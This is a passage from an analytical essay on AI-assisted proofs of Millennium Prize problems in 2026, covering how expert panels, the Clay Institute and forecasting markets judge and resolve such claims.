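Mathematicians understood these last two steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the bound, which seems to need most of modern number theory to prove. Tao's early impression was that the proof used the full power of the Langlands programme, a large set of conjectures and theorems linking different parts of mathematics. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI models, reduces the bound to 13 simpler statements but proves none of them outright.

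The proof is getting easier to handle, though. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. Rubinstein checked the shorter version the next day, and it passed.

### Does a proof have to be understood?

In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) argue that neither of these Millennium problems has really been solved yet. They distinguish a logical proof, which is a chain of steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. In the past the two nearly always went together, because nobody could write a long logical proof without understanding it. In their view, AI has separated the two, and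 a formal certificate on its own is only an answer, not a solution. They cite the institute's own page on Navier–Stokes, according to which a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

De Toffoli and Duede also acknowledge the opposite failing. The mathematician William Thurston announced a major theorem with proofs too incomplete for others to build on, and critics said this blocked progress in the area. De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution has to be both correct and intelligible.

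Tao similarly regards solving a famous problem as a stand-in for the real goal, which is mathematical insight. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem has little direct use, since engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how far they can trust the equations. On 3 September, before either announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. In *If math is more than proof*, the mathematician and video maker Grant Sanderson (2026) proposes giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit that has gone to new proofs.

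The main counterargument is that many people need only the answer. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those became unconditional on 20 November, and people can use them without understanding the proof's 17 million lines. By this measure the proof was significant on the day it appeared.

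But if Radziwiłł is right, the quasi-Riemann proof had established most of the consequences six weeks earlier. Hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, so the answer surprised almost nobody. Most mathematicians hoped a proof would bring new ideas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes Tao as saying in March that such problems are prized partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams wrote on 24 November that the proof was still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contained either.

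That uncertainty is a reason to reject the word "empty" in the title of De Toffoli and Duede's second essay. Whether people understand a proof depends on who they are and can change over time. Experts found Perelman's proof sketchy until others had spent years filling in the details, and few would now say that he gave only an answer. In the terms Duede and Friedman used earlier, Alpöge and Claude bridged the gap in knowledge about whether the hypothesis is true, but left open the gap about why it is true.

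Understanding is also hard to apply as a criterion. Anyone with a large enough computer can check the answers to Buzzard's four questions, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether mathematicians understand a proof. The signs are mostly indirect, such as a shorter argument, a course that teaches the proof, or a new theorem that uses its methods. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The turnout shows how much they wanted an explanation, and the institute may also count such a gathering as evidence of acceptance.

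The Clay Mathematics Institute still requires human understanding of a proof. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the verified proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" but described the road to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" as arduous. The institute conceded that its rules date from when formal verification was much less developed, but said it still held to their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

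The rules require general acceptance and don't mention understanding, but until recently mathematicians accepted a theorem only once enough of them had understood its proof. They accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day, though they may take years to understand it. If acceptance means being sure that the theorem is true, the proof has probably met that condition already. The December statement suggests that the institute will wait for more. The institute has some flexibility about publication, since it can relax its journal requirements if experts advise that a solution is likely to be correct, and in Perelman's case it let other people write the explanation. It has less flexibility about timing. Even if a journal had published the Riemann proof on the day Alpöge released it, the institute could not award the prize before 20 November 2028.

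## The Yang–Mills proof and the judgement of expert panels

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis convinced mathematicians within about a day, partly because other people had written its formal statement in advance. Nobody had settled on a formal statement for quantum Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another Millennium Prize problem. On 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced that its models had proved that the theory exists. Lean had accepted the proof, but somebody still had to decide whether the theorem in the Lean file was the one OpenAI had announced. OpenAI left that to an expert panel, a named group asked to judge one claim or one set of claims. David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, chaired the five-member panel.

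### What the models proved

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed a kind of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), four Nobel Prizes in physics depend on it. Physicists use the theory through approximations and simulations, which work very well. But as 4gravitons explains in *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), nobody had proved that the exact theory exists in the mathematician's sense, meaning that it satisfies a consistent set of axioms.

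The proof starts from a grid, according to Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, a report on a Russian technology site. It replaces continuous space and time with tiny cells and then shrinks the cells towards zero. In the standard version of this method, which the physicist Kenneth Wilson introduced in 1974, each link between neighbouring grid points carries an N × N matrix that represents the field there. Multiplying the four matrices around a small square gives a matrix U for that square, and U is further from the identity matrix where the field is stronger. Every arrangement of the field then gets a weight of e^(−S), where

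S = β × the sum over all squares of (1 − Re tr U / N)

Here Re tr U is the real part of the sum of U's diagonal entries, and β is larger when the force is weaker. The theory's predictions are weighted averages over all the arrangements, and a computer can estimate them on a small grid.

Shrinking the cells is the hard part, because the averages settle on sensible values only if the strength of the force changes at the right rate. Gross shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering that this force weakens at short distances. It weakens very slowly: the square of the coupling, which measures the strength, falls roughly as 1/ln(1/a), where a is the size of a cell as a fraction of some fixed length. Halving it from its value at a = 1/100 means shrinking the cells to a = 1/10,000. Earlier attempts at a proof had serious difficulty with this step. OpenAI's models overcame it for pure Yang–Mills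 theory, which contains the fields that carry the force but no matter.

The prize problem also asks for a proof of the mass gap, which is still missing. A theory has a mass gap if exciting the field takes at least some fixed amount of energy above that of empty space. Light has no mass gap, because a light wave can carry as little energy as one likes. Experiments and simulations indicate that the strong force has one, and in simulations the lightest excitation has a little under twice the mass of a proton. Yang was troubled by a similar problem in 1954. According to DoNews, his equations seemed to require charged particles without mass, which nobody had seen, and Wolfgang Pauli had earlier derived something similar but had not published it for that reason. OpenAI's models proved that the theory makes sense, but they did not prove the mass gap, which would answer Pauli's worry for the strong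 force.

The proof also leaves open whether the theory is unique when the region it describes grows to infinite size. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 shows how uniqueness can fail. Taking every second term gives a limit of 0 or 1, depending on the starting term.

### Who chose the panel

OpenAI announced two other results that day, one in harmonic analysis and one in the theory of computation. It called all the manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand them. According to DoNews, the shepherds were to read and verify the proofs, explain them, check the credit given to earlier work, and decide how to release the material. The experts recommended a different release strategy for each of the three results, so they probably did more than approve the company's plan.

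For Yang–Mills, OpenAI approached Gross, who chose the other panel members. According to the blog 4gravitons, Gross isn't known for this kind of mathematics. Arthur Jaffe did much of the work of making such theories rigorous, and he wrote the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten. Michael Douglas has kept track of progress on the problem for twenty years. Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov are mathematically strong physicists, though the blogger knew of no direct connection between them and the topic. This is a reasonable mixture, since two members knew the problem very well and the others were less likely to favour a particular approach to it.

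OpenAI may have gone to Gross to win the approval of a pillar of theoretical physics, as 4gravitons thought, but that wouldn't show that the panel was lenient.

KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* described the group as a collaboration to interpret an AI result. The members called themselves the Shepherding Committee and issued numbered statements. In the second, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, issued on 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) attached a list of their rules and procedures and promised to announce any release a full day in advance. Their main rule was to check important unsolicited claims before passing them on. They wanted a policy they could apply to anyone, not only OpenAI.

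### A theorem that was slightly too weak

The committee began with the Lean proof of pure Yang–Mills theory. Its members checked whether the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal proof agreed with the written one. They did not need to check the logic because Lean had already checked it.

The theorem OpenAI had put forward did not quite establish that the construction was Yang–Mills theory. In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues called it "a bit too weak". They had written stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

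A theorem can be valid and still not solve the intended problem. In an extreme case, the formal statement might be only that some quantum theory in four dimensions satisfies the standard axioms. That has been known for decades, because a theory of particles that never affect one another satisfies them. A proof would be correct but would establish nothing about Yang–Mills. To rule this out, the official description of the prize problem requires a theory that is not trivial and that behaves at short distances as Gross's discovery predicts. OpenAI's theorem was much closer to the intended result, but it had the same kind of gap.

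No proof checker could have found it. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a sentence, but defining Yang–Mills theory takes pages, and specialists have argued for years over what would count as constructing it. The blogger 4gravitons had expected the problem to resist AI because any solver would have to persuade people that their approach was a valid one. The committee made that judgement, and the expectation now looks too pessimistic.

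Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. Referees had the same complaint about models' answers in the First Proof rounds. The omission matters more here because constructing such theories is the life's work of a small number of people. Anyone expert enough to notice the missing names is likely to know those people well or to be one of them, which makes such experts slightly less reliable judges of how much credit the omitted work deserves.

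The committee's members have admitted that their endorsement has a limit. They can say with confidence that the result holds, but much less about which new ideas made it possible. According to Antipov, the proof is so long and intricate that experienced physicists have not fully followed it. They used OpenAI's own model Astra to study the code, and it might share a blind spot with the OpenAI model that wrote the proof. However, Lean checked the logic, so it doesn't depend on Astra, and the members did catch the weak theorem.

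### The quarrel over the hidden proof

For two weeks only five people outside OpenAI could read the proof, as Lausson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* the day after the announcement. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians and physicists who advise AI companies on releasing results, asked for immediate publication. It argued, in a passage theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on 27 October, that understanding should develop in the open, with "everyone given the same access". It also argued that there was no scientific reason for further delay, because OpenAI had said it was only waiting for the Lean version, which was now complete. Witten was a member of AGMAI, so the two people who wrote the official problem description belonged to groups on opposite sides.

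The critics had a strong practical case. Outsiders found the errors in the A-Lab's materials because the team had published its X-ray data. A closed group also gets a head start on any follow-up work, and other people were already working on this problem, including Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who had posted their unfinished attempt online. According to OpenAI's rough timeline, its proof came before that post.

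The committee answered that its findings justified the wait. If OpenAI had simply posted the files, readers would have had a valid proof with the wrong credits, and the theorem it proved would not quite have supported the announcement. Douglas and colleagues proposed holding such material for a short, fixed period so that it comes out with an account of what it establishes. They compared this to the few days a preprint server holds submissions for moderators to look at.

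That argument justifies delaying the announcement as much as it justifies delaying the proof. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October and the evidence came out on 10 November, so newspapers could report the claim for 15 days before specialists could test it.

The committee promised to release the Lean version first, while the written proof of 1,147 pages would have to wait, according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026). Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026) reported that the committee gave a day's notice on 9 November and put the files online on the 10th, with a part still missing.

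On 25 November the committee gave way, although its members still thought a check before release was valuable. They wrote that a group should not set the policy it applies, and that physicists should settle the matter in an open discussion, preferably under a professional society. Until then, the committee would not delay any releases. The same day, it released everything else it had from OpenAI, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it already knew of.

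Besides pure Yang–Mills theory, OpenAI's announcement covered quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks, and theories that extend the Standard Model of particle physics to very small scales. The committee's verdict does not yet cover these other theories.

### Ranking discoveries in pairs

The committee judged correctness and attribution. It didn't need to judge whether the problem was important, because the Clay Mathematics Institute had done that in 2000. Most AI results come without such a prior judgement, so a panel has to judge their significance itself.

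Asking experts for comparisons instead of scores can make this easier. For *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), an article in The Atlantic, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked physicists from leading universities which of two Nobel-winning discoveries was more important, such as the neutron or the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. The 93 physicists judged 1,370 pairs, about 15 each. Collison and Nielsen then scored each decade by the chance that a discovery made in it would be judged more important than one from another decade.

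The 1910s, 1920s and 1930s scored highest, and every decade from the 1940s to the 1980s scored lower than all three. Scores partly recovered in the 1960s because of the cosmic microwave background and the Standard Model, which is built on Yang–Mills theory. Similar surveys in chemistry and medicine suggested at most a small improvement in the second half of the century. Collison and Nielsen left out the 1990s because only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel Prize by then.

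Comparisons have a real advantage over scores, because it no longer matters how strict each judge is. They also allow a consistency check. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning such choices into a ranking, each item has a strength, and

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If judges prefer A to B two times in three, and B to C two times in three, then A is twice as strong as B and four times as strong as C, so they should prefer A to C 80% of the time. If they prefer A to C only half the time, no single scale of importance fits their choices, and the panel is probably judging different pairs by different criteria.

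But the physicists were judging discoveries at least thirty years old, with textbooks and later prizes to guide them. They knew that quantum mechanics had led to the transistor, whereas someone asked in 1927 would have had to guess at its consequences. The survey can't separate the importance of the early discoveries from their fame, and physicists may favour the work they learned first as students. It also compared discoveries only within a single subject, because very few people know enough to say whether the existence of Yang–Mills theory matters more than a new drug for scarred lungs.

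*TASTE* (August 2026) is a more recent test that uses work too new to have a reputation. Baig, Joren and Benton took 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. They estimated that people would match the experts' choices 77% of the time. The best AI model matched them 60% of the time.

People agreed with the experts on 77% of the pairs, which is fairly good. Since chance agreement would be 50%, this corresponds to a kappa of 0.54, compared with an average of 0.17 for journal referees. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it fits the idea that choosing between two things is easier than grading one. People still disagreed with the experts on nearly a quarter of the pairs, and we shouldn't expect the model to match the experts much more often than other people do.

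The model's 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. With 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so its true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. In November Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Astra scored slightly below chance, and two other models scored at about chance. Models of this generation were by then resolving famous problems, so being good at solving problems evidently does not give a model the experts' taste.

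The experts' choices are opinions too. Nobody will know for years which proposals would have succeeded, and a model that disagrees with the experts may sometimes be right.

### Who sits on the panel and who speaks first

If experts in a field disagree, the choice of panel members can decide the verdict before anyone reads the material. Suppose 40% of the specialists in a field consider a result a major advance. A panel of five drawn at random has a 32% chance of having a majority who hold that view. If the person choosing the panel draws from a circle in which 70% hold it, the chance rises to 84%. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to know and respect colleagues who share their interests.

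Studies confirm that judges' closeness to the work affects their evaluations. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals, producing 2,130 pairings. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel ones. By contrast, the economist Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers at the National Institutes of Health favoured work related to their own. They were also better at telling good work from bad in their own area, and on balance their knowledge slightly outweighed their bias. Filling a panel with outsiders to make it impartial can therefore make its decisions worse.

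The penalty for novelty is the more worrying finding for judging AI discoveries, because a panel may give lower scores to the novel results it was set up to find.

Discussion also changes verdicts. Grant reviewers who discuss proposals end up agreeing with one another but not with other panels. *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (Teplitskiy et al., 2019) shows part of the reason. In this experiment, 277 medical faculty members scored 47 research proposals, then saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers. The faculty members changed their scores 47% of the time. Women did so 13% more often than men, and very highly cited scientists 24% less often than everyone else. Reviewers who had given a very low score seldom raised it.

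After a discussion, a panel's verdict leans towards the views of its most famous members and its harshest critics. A simple remedy is to have each member write down a judgement before the group talks, and to publish those judgements along with the final one. The nine mathematicians who checked the unit-distance proof did something close to this when they added separate comments to their joint paper. But the Yang–Mills committee's statements of 3 and 25 November each have a single text under five names, so an outsider can't tell whether Jaffe and Klebanov, for example, agreed about the weak theorem.

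### What independence takes

AGMAI is a useful comparison because it also began with a call from OpenAI, which approached some of AGMAI's eventual members about setting up an external advisory board. According to AGMAI's website, those members agreed with OpenAI to form an independent group instead and invited the other members themselves.

| | Yang–Mills committee | AGMAI |
|---|---|---|
| How it began | OpenAI brought Gross a proof | OpenAI proposed an advisory board |
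| Who chose the members | Gross | The first members, who invited the others |
| Task | Judge particular proofs and their credits | Advise any AI company on releasing results |
| Control over release | Yes, given up on 25 November | None |

AGMAI's members take no payment and publish their recommendations. Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne and London, wrote *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) the day after the group's launch because people were already speculating about its ties to the company. He says that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides the members' technical support, that nobody else takes part in their conversations, and that they have signed nothing restricting what they say in public, apart from the obvious duty of confidentiality.

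These conditions protect a panel's freedom to say no, but they don't give it anything to examine. AGMAI can't make OpenAI release a proof, whereas the Yang–Mills committee had the files and could write its own tests. Access to the evidence matters at least as much as independence from the company, because a panel that sees only what the company selects can be honest and still wrong. Without the prompts, for instance, no panel could have settled what the internal model contributed to the gluon formula.

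The committee's best safeguard was that other people could eventually check its work. Anyone can now run the Lean files, read the stronger tests, and argue that those are also too weak. This is possible because the committee found a gap in a definition and a missing citation, and others can confirm both once someone points them out. A judgement that a result is important can't be checked in the same way, so trust in it has to depend more on the choice of members and the record of their separate opinions.

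Rival submissions will test the committee's promise to treat everyone alike. The committee has offered to look at other work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory and has received several submissions, but it can't commit to reviewing them all. Researchers who submitted work can still publish it whenever they like.

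## Forecasting questions about AI discoveries

The writer of a forecasting question has to choose the test before there is anything to judge, often years before, whereas the Yang–Mills committee could choose its tests after reading the proof. People forecast AI discoveries on Metaculus, where they compete for accuracy, on Manifold, where they trade with play money, and on real-money exchanges such as Kalshi.

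### What a forecast measures

A forecasting question has a deadline and a resolution criterion. When the time comes, somebody compares events with the criterion and resolves the question yes or no. The forecast therefore covers the judge as well as the event:

P(resolves yes) ≈ P(the event happens) × P(the judge accepts it in time, if it happens)

A forecaster who thinks AI has a 60% chance of solving a famous problem, and that a solution would have a 30% chance of being officially recognized before the deadline, should answer 18%. A forecaster who puts those chances at 20% and 90% should also answer 18%. Readers who see only the 18% can't tell which view the forecaster holds.

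In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The median answers of 277 experts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025).

Dan Mayland, a co-author of the survey and a forecaster with a strong record, answered 2% for 2027. He explains why in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute declares it solved, and the institute waits two years after publication, so only a solution published by the end of 2025 could count in time.

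OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, but the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve no. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. If the question resolves no, Mayland's 2% will score 0.0004 and the median expert's 10% will score 0.01. Somebody who foresaw in 2025 that AI would solve one of the problems within about a year, and so answered 90%, would score 0.81, by far the worst of the three, despite being the most right about AI.

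### AlphaFold under three criteria

The facts about AlphaFold are no longer in dispute, but the answer still changes with the wording.

| Criterion | Does AlphaFold meet it? |
|---|---|
| An AI wins a Nobel Prize | No. The Academy named Hassabis and Jumper |
| Work done with an AI wins one | Yes, in October 2024, on most readings |
| Experts judge the work worthy of one | Probably, perhaps as early as 2020, depending on the experts |

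The first criterion is clear but mostly measures something other than science. Because the Nobel science prizes go only to people, someone who expects AI to make ten great discoveries by 2035 could still expect it never to win. Forecasts reflect this. The median answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022) was June 2039 in July 2025 and December 2045 in November 2025, when forecasters put nearly 19% of the probability after 2199. With fewer than 70 forecasters and such widely spread dates, a few changed answers can move the median by years.

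The second criterion also has a gap, because a strict reader could say that building an AI system isn't work done *with* one. Metaculus avoided this problem in *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize* by asking about the creators. The question resolved yes without anyone having to decide how much of the discovery to credit to AlphaFold.

The third criterion is closest to what most people want to know, and it causes the most trouble. The one-line criterion for the Manifold market *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030* excludes obscure theorems and technical tasks and requires "Nobel Prize worth work in a legitimate field". One trader pointed out that AlphaFold's developers had won the $3 million Breakthrough Prize, and thought the market should perhaps have resolved already. Another suggested resolving it once AlphaFold's odds of a Nobel stayed above 95%, which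 would make the outcome depend on another forecast.

At one point traders put the chance at 86%. If AlphaFold counted, the price should have been close to 100%, so some of the remaining 14% presumably reflected doubt about whether the question's writer meant to include it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as hard to judge, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

### The Millennium questions after the proofs

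Before the proofs of 2026, forecasters could choose from many questions about AI and the Millennium problems. On Metaculus, the outcome of isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) depends on the words "by AI", while *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. On Manifold, a market that runs to 2035 bars people from adding any new mathematical insight, and *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* covers only one team. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, a real-money market, pays out only on an official award, whoever solves the problem.

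| Question | Forecast before the proofs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves the next problem (isinlor) | 38%, November 2025 | Depends on what "by AI" covers |
| An independent AI does it, in a journal (Metaculus) | Median of December 2035, in June 2026 | Needs a journal and proof of independence |
| AI does it with no new human insight by 2035 (Manifold) | 50%, February 2026 | Alpöge's guidance probably rules out the Riemann proof |
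| DeepMind's team solves Navier–Stokes (Manifold) | 22% | OpenAI's proof doesn't count |
| Clay awards a prize before 2030 (Solflare) | 38%, June 2026 | Possible if a journal publishes a solution by the end of 2027 |

Even "by AI" has no agreed meaning in the case of Navier–Stokes. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI, but the article's summary credits "Mathematicians at OpenAI". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper lists OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

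The real-money market has a different flaw, which is that its rules are ambiguous about Navier–Stokes. They require "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". A proof of breakdown would prove one of the stated options, but it would also disprove the idea that solutions always stay smooth. If the institute pays for such a proof before it pays for Riemann, both sides of the bet could reasonably claim to have won.

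Its prices were also odd. In June 2026 traders gave a 13% chance to an award before 2028, though the two-year wait had already made one almost impossible. A trader who knew the rules could have bet against an award at 87 cents on the dollar and earned about 15% by the end of 2027.

Small differences in the sources a question accepts also matter. The rules in Struct's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025* accepted an official award "or otherwise" an announcement by the institute that somebody had solved a problem. If that market had run a year past its 2025 close, its traders would now be arguing over whether the institute's statement that Navier–Stokes had "apparently been settled" counted. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* doesn't require the institute's recognition, so it could resolve yes years before the others.

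Some criteria contain plain mistakes. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* accepts "an officially accepted CMI submission", but the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) doesn't take submissions. Another Manifold market, which resolved no in July 2025, listed "the Diophantine Equation" among the open problems and left out P versus NP.

Forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis much later than it came. In November 2025 the Metaculus forecast was December 2059. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecast had moved to the 2040s by July 2026 and was still about 2035 just before the announcement on 20 November. He adds that many forecasters don't keep their answers up to date, so they probably expected a somewhat earlier date by then. When somebody asked Claude how likely a proof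 was within a 40-day window, it gave 0.05%. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest error was failing to notice that the question was evidence, since people rarely ask such a thing without a reason.

Within about a week, traders raised the market probability of a solution to P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. They put 16% on a verified solution in the 37 days left in 2026. Mowshowitz thought 5% was too low but that the jump was an overreaction.

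### Surveys and definitions

Surveys usually let respondents decide what counts as a discovery, so most people never see a resolution criterion. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports that 91% of the company's responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

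Part of the gap surely reflects a real disagreement about the pace of progress. But a researcher may count the unit-distance result as "Nobel-level", while someone else may take the term to mean an AI winning a Nobel Prize. "Capable of" also sets a lower bar than making the discovery. The survey is decent evidence of the mood inside an AI company, but nobody will be able to say in 2030 which group was right.

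FRI tries to avoid this with definitions, but respondents still interpreted "substantially assist" differently, and those who read it broadly tended to give higher probabilities for the Millennium problems than those who read it narrowly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in all the forecasts to disagreement between experts. Some unknown part of that is disagreement about words. Mayland warns that a badly defined question can get "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

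The panel also forecast the share of sales of newly approved drugs that would come from AI-discovered ones. The median expert said 25% by 2040, and the panel's superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accuracy, said 45%. The definition covers drugs discovered with "AI methods available after 2022", which could mean methods that first appeared after 2022 or any method still in use by then. Insilico Medicine had designed rentosertib by that date, so the drug might count only on the second reading. Some respondents also wondered whether older statistical techniques counted as AI.

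The panel's question about general progress has a deeper problem, because respondents may have been predicting either how the panel would vote or how likely each outcome was. The question describes three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, autonomous researchers compress years of work into days, weeks or months, and in the slow one nearly all real breakthroughs still come from laboratories that people run. Respondents had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match. The average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues report the first figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But somebody who is certain that the panel will split exactly that way gives rapid progress no chance of being the most popular choice.

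FRI's question about FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, is much more precise. FRI will resolve it using Epoch AI's published scores or, if those are missing, consult at least three outside specialists. It can also adjust or discard a score if the problems leaked into a model's training. This works because a percentage on a fixed set of problems is easy to define, but that percentage is little evidence of whether any of the answers would matter to anyone.

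### Resolution councils

Another way to settle a vague question is to appoint judges in advance and have people forecast their verdict. An early attempt was the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteer AI researchers managed by the organisation Parallel Forecast. Its founders intended it to settle questions that public records can't answer.

One of the founders' examples was the board game Othello. Suppose somebody predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program would reach superhuman strength at Othello only by playing itself. The techniques arrived in time, but the founders counted the prediction as strictly wrong because nobody had built the program. A council could rule on whether somebody could have built it. Answering Anthropic's question about what AI will be "capable of" requires the same kind of ruling.

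Platforms could apply through Parallel Forecast's *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request* form and were promised a reply within a week on whether the council would take the case. The founders also suggested choosing the voting members for each verdict at random, a sensible protection against friendly judges. There is little sign that the council became a regular part of forecasting. The form still has placeholder text in an alert box, and the questions above rely on prizes, journals, separate panels or their own writers.

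The group also kept a dictionary of forecasting terms. Parallel Forecast's *Open Problems* leaves open how to handle big, vague terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). One option is to number several definitions, as AGI.d1, AGI.d2 and so on. That would suit "Nobel-worthy" quite well, since a forecaster could give a separate probability for each of the three criteria in the AlphaFold table.

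FRI's Millennium question applies the council idea to a discovery. An AI system has substantially assisted if five mathematicians from the relevant field would agree that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Alpöge's Riemann proof should pass easily. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is less certain, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed the method, and a panellist who cares only about fluids without an outside force might doubt its importance. The result could also depend on whether the panel must be unanimous. If each member independently had a 70% chance of agreeing, a majority would agree 84% of the time, but all five only 17%. The panel is unlikely to rule before 2028, because the institute has to recognise a solution first.

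Metaculus has its own council for ambiguous or disputed questions, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus resolution council*. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question usually decides. In December 2025, for example, traders in Manifold's *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* were betting on what would happen to a Lean proof of Navier–Stokes that Budden claimed to have. The possible outcomes included acceptance by mathematicians, a bug in Lean and various other failures. On 21 December the question's writer ruled that the most complete version would count if Budden released several, and two days later clarified which kind of failure took priority. These rulings were reasonable, but each could change the value of shares people had already bought.

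### Who gains from the wording

Traders can profit by betting on the literal wording of a criterion when others are betting on its intent, as Mayland did legitimately with the two-year rule. They could also try to change the facts. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* warns that with enough money at stake, forecasters may act to meet a criterion without bringing about what the question writer cared about. This already seems to happen in Polymarket's bitcoin markets, where a Stanford study blames contract design for settlement manipulation, according to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026).

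Traders can't easily influence the Clay Mathematics Institute, whereas they can briefly move the price of a coin. The sums bet have also been small. Struct's market on the Millennium problems had a volume of $50,000, while traders put more than $5.4 billion into Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on the winner of the 2026 World Cup.

Inside information is a more realistic worry. OpenAI's staff and a few mathematicians knew about the Navier–Stokes proof before the public did. The real-money market bars anyone with "material, non-public information", along with employees of the organisations that can confirm the result. This rule is fair to the other traders, but it keeps the best-informed people's knowledge out of the price.

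Question writers influence prediction markets, since a short, dramatic question draws more traders than a careful one. On Manifold, the writer can also trade on the question and decide how it resolves. FRI's question about progress scenarios has a similar conflict of interest, because the experts who made forecasts in 2025 belong to the panel that will vote on the outcome in 2030. An expert who predicted slow progress may be reluctant to admit that it was rapid.

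AI developers influence forecasts first of all through their public statements. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that DeepMind was close to solving one of the Millennium problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Mayland calls this the biggest factor in his 40% forecast for 2030, which was about twice the panel's median. Other forecasters who gave high probabilities also cited it. Sceptics could quote the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about these problems. Hassabis was closer to the truth, though a rival company was the first to solve one.

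Developers also control the evidence on attribution. They usually hold the only prompts and logs, and they decide whether a paper lists a model, their employees or the company as its author. A question writer can state in advance that a claim of autonomy fails unless the company publishes its logs.

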